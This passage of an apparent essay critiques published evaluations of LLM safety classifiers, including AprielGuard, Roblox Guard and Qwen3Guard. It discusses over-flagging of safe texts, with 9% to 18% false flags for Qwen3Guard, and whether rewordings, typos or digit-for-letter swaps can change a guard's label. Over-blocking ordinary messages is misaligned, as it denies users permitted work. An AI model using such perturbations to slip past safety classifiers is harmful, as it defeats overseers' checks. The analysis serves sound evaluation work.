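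This last figure depends on the mix of texts. If only 1% of a company's 10,000 messages were unsafe, a guard with the same error rates would correctly flag 89 messages and wrongly flag 1,089, so fewer than 8% of its warnings would be correct. Ordinary messages may be easier to classify than those in the datasets, so the actual share of correct warnings could be higher, but a buyer can't assume it will be close to 87%.

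To make the guard less sensitive to surface changes, Kasundra and colleagues added typing errors, paraphrases and digits in place of letters to the training data. They don't report whether this worked. None of their results compares the guard's labels for the same text with and without such a change.

They already had much of what they needed for a test on pairs. For example, they translated their public test sets into eight languages and reported a score for each. Every translation has an English original, so they could have counted how often translation changed the guard's label. They also inserted harmful passages into harmless long documents, which is a label-changing edit, but reported only overall scores for the 282 documents in that test.

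Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe Roblox Guard 1.0, from the company behind the Roblox gaming platform, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They also report no tests on pairs. For each of 13 benchmarks, they give only the *F1 score*, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of warnings that are correct. They argue that the benchmarks are diverse enough to be a reliable proxy for how the guard will handle unfamiliar categories and styles.

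Testing on different benchmarks reveals some failures. On Roblox's own benchmark, Roblox Guard scored 79.6% and Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5%, so a guard that suits one company's rules may be useless under another's. But none of these scores measures whether a guard gives the same label when someone rewords a message.

An F1 score alone is also a poor basis for a release decision because it can hide large differences in the kinds of errors a guard makes. In tests by Kasundra and colleagues, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.89 in its loose setting and 0.88 in its strict one, but it wrongly flagged 9% of safe texts in the loose setting and 18% in the strict one. A company that has to handle complaints about blocked messages would care a great deal about this difference.

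Both teams used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that contrasts safe requests with similar-sounding unsafe ones. AprielGuard scored 0.94 without written reasoning, and Roblox Guard scored 86.4%. Neither team reports how often its guard classified both a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart correctly, or describes any limits the guard had to meet before release. A company that wants to know how either guard responds to its own customers' rewordings and typing errors will have to write the test pairs itself.
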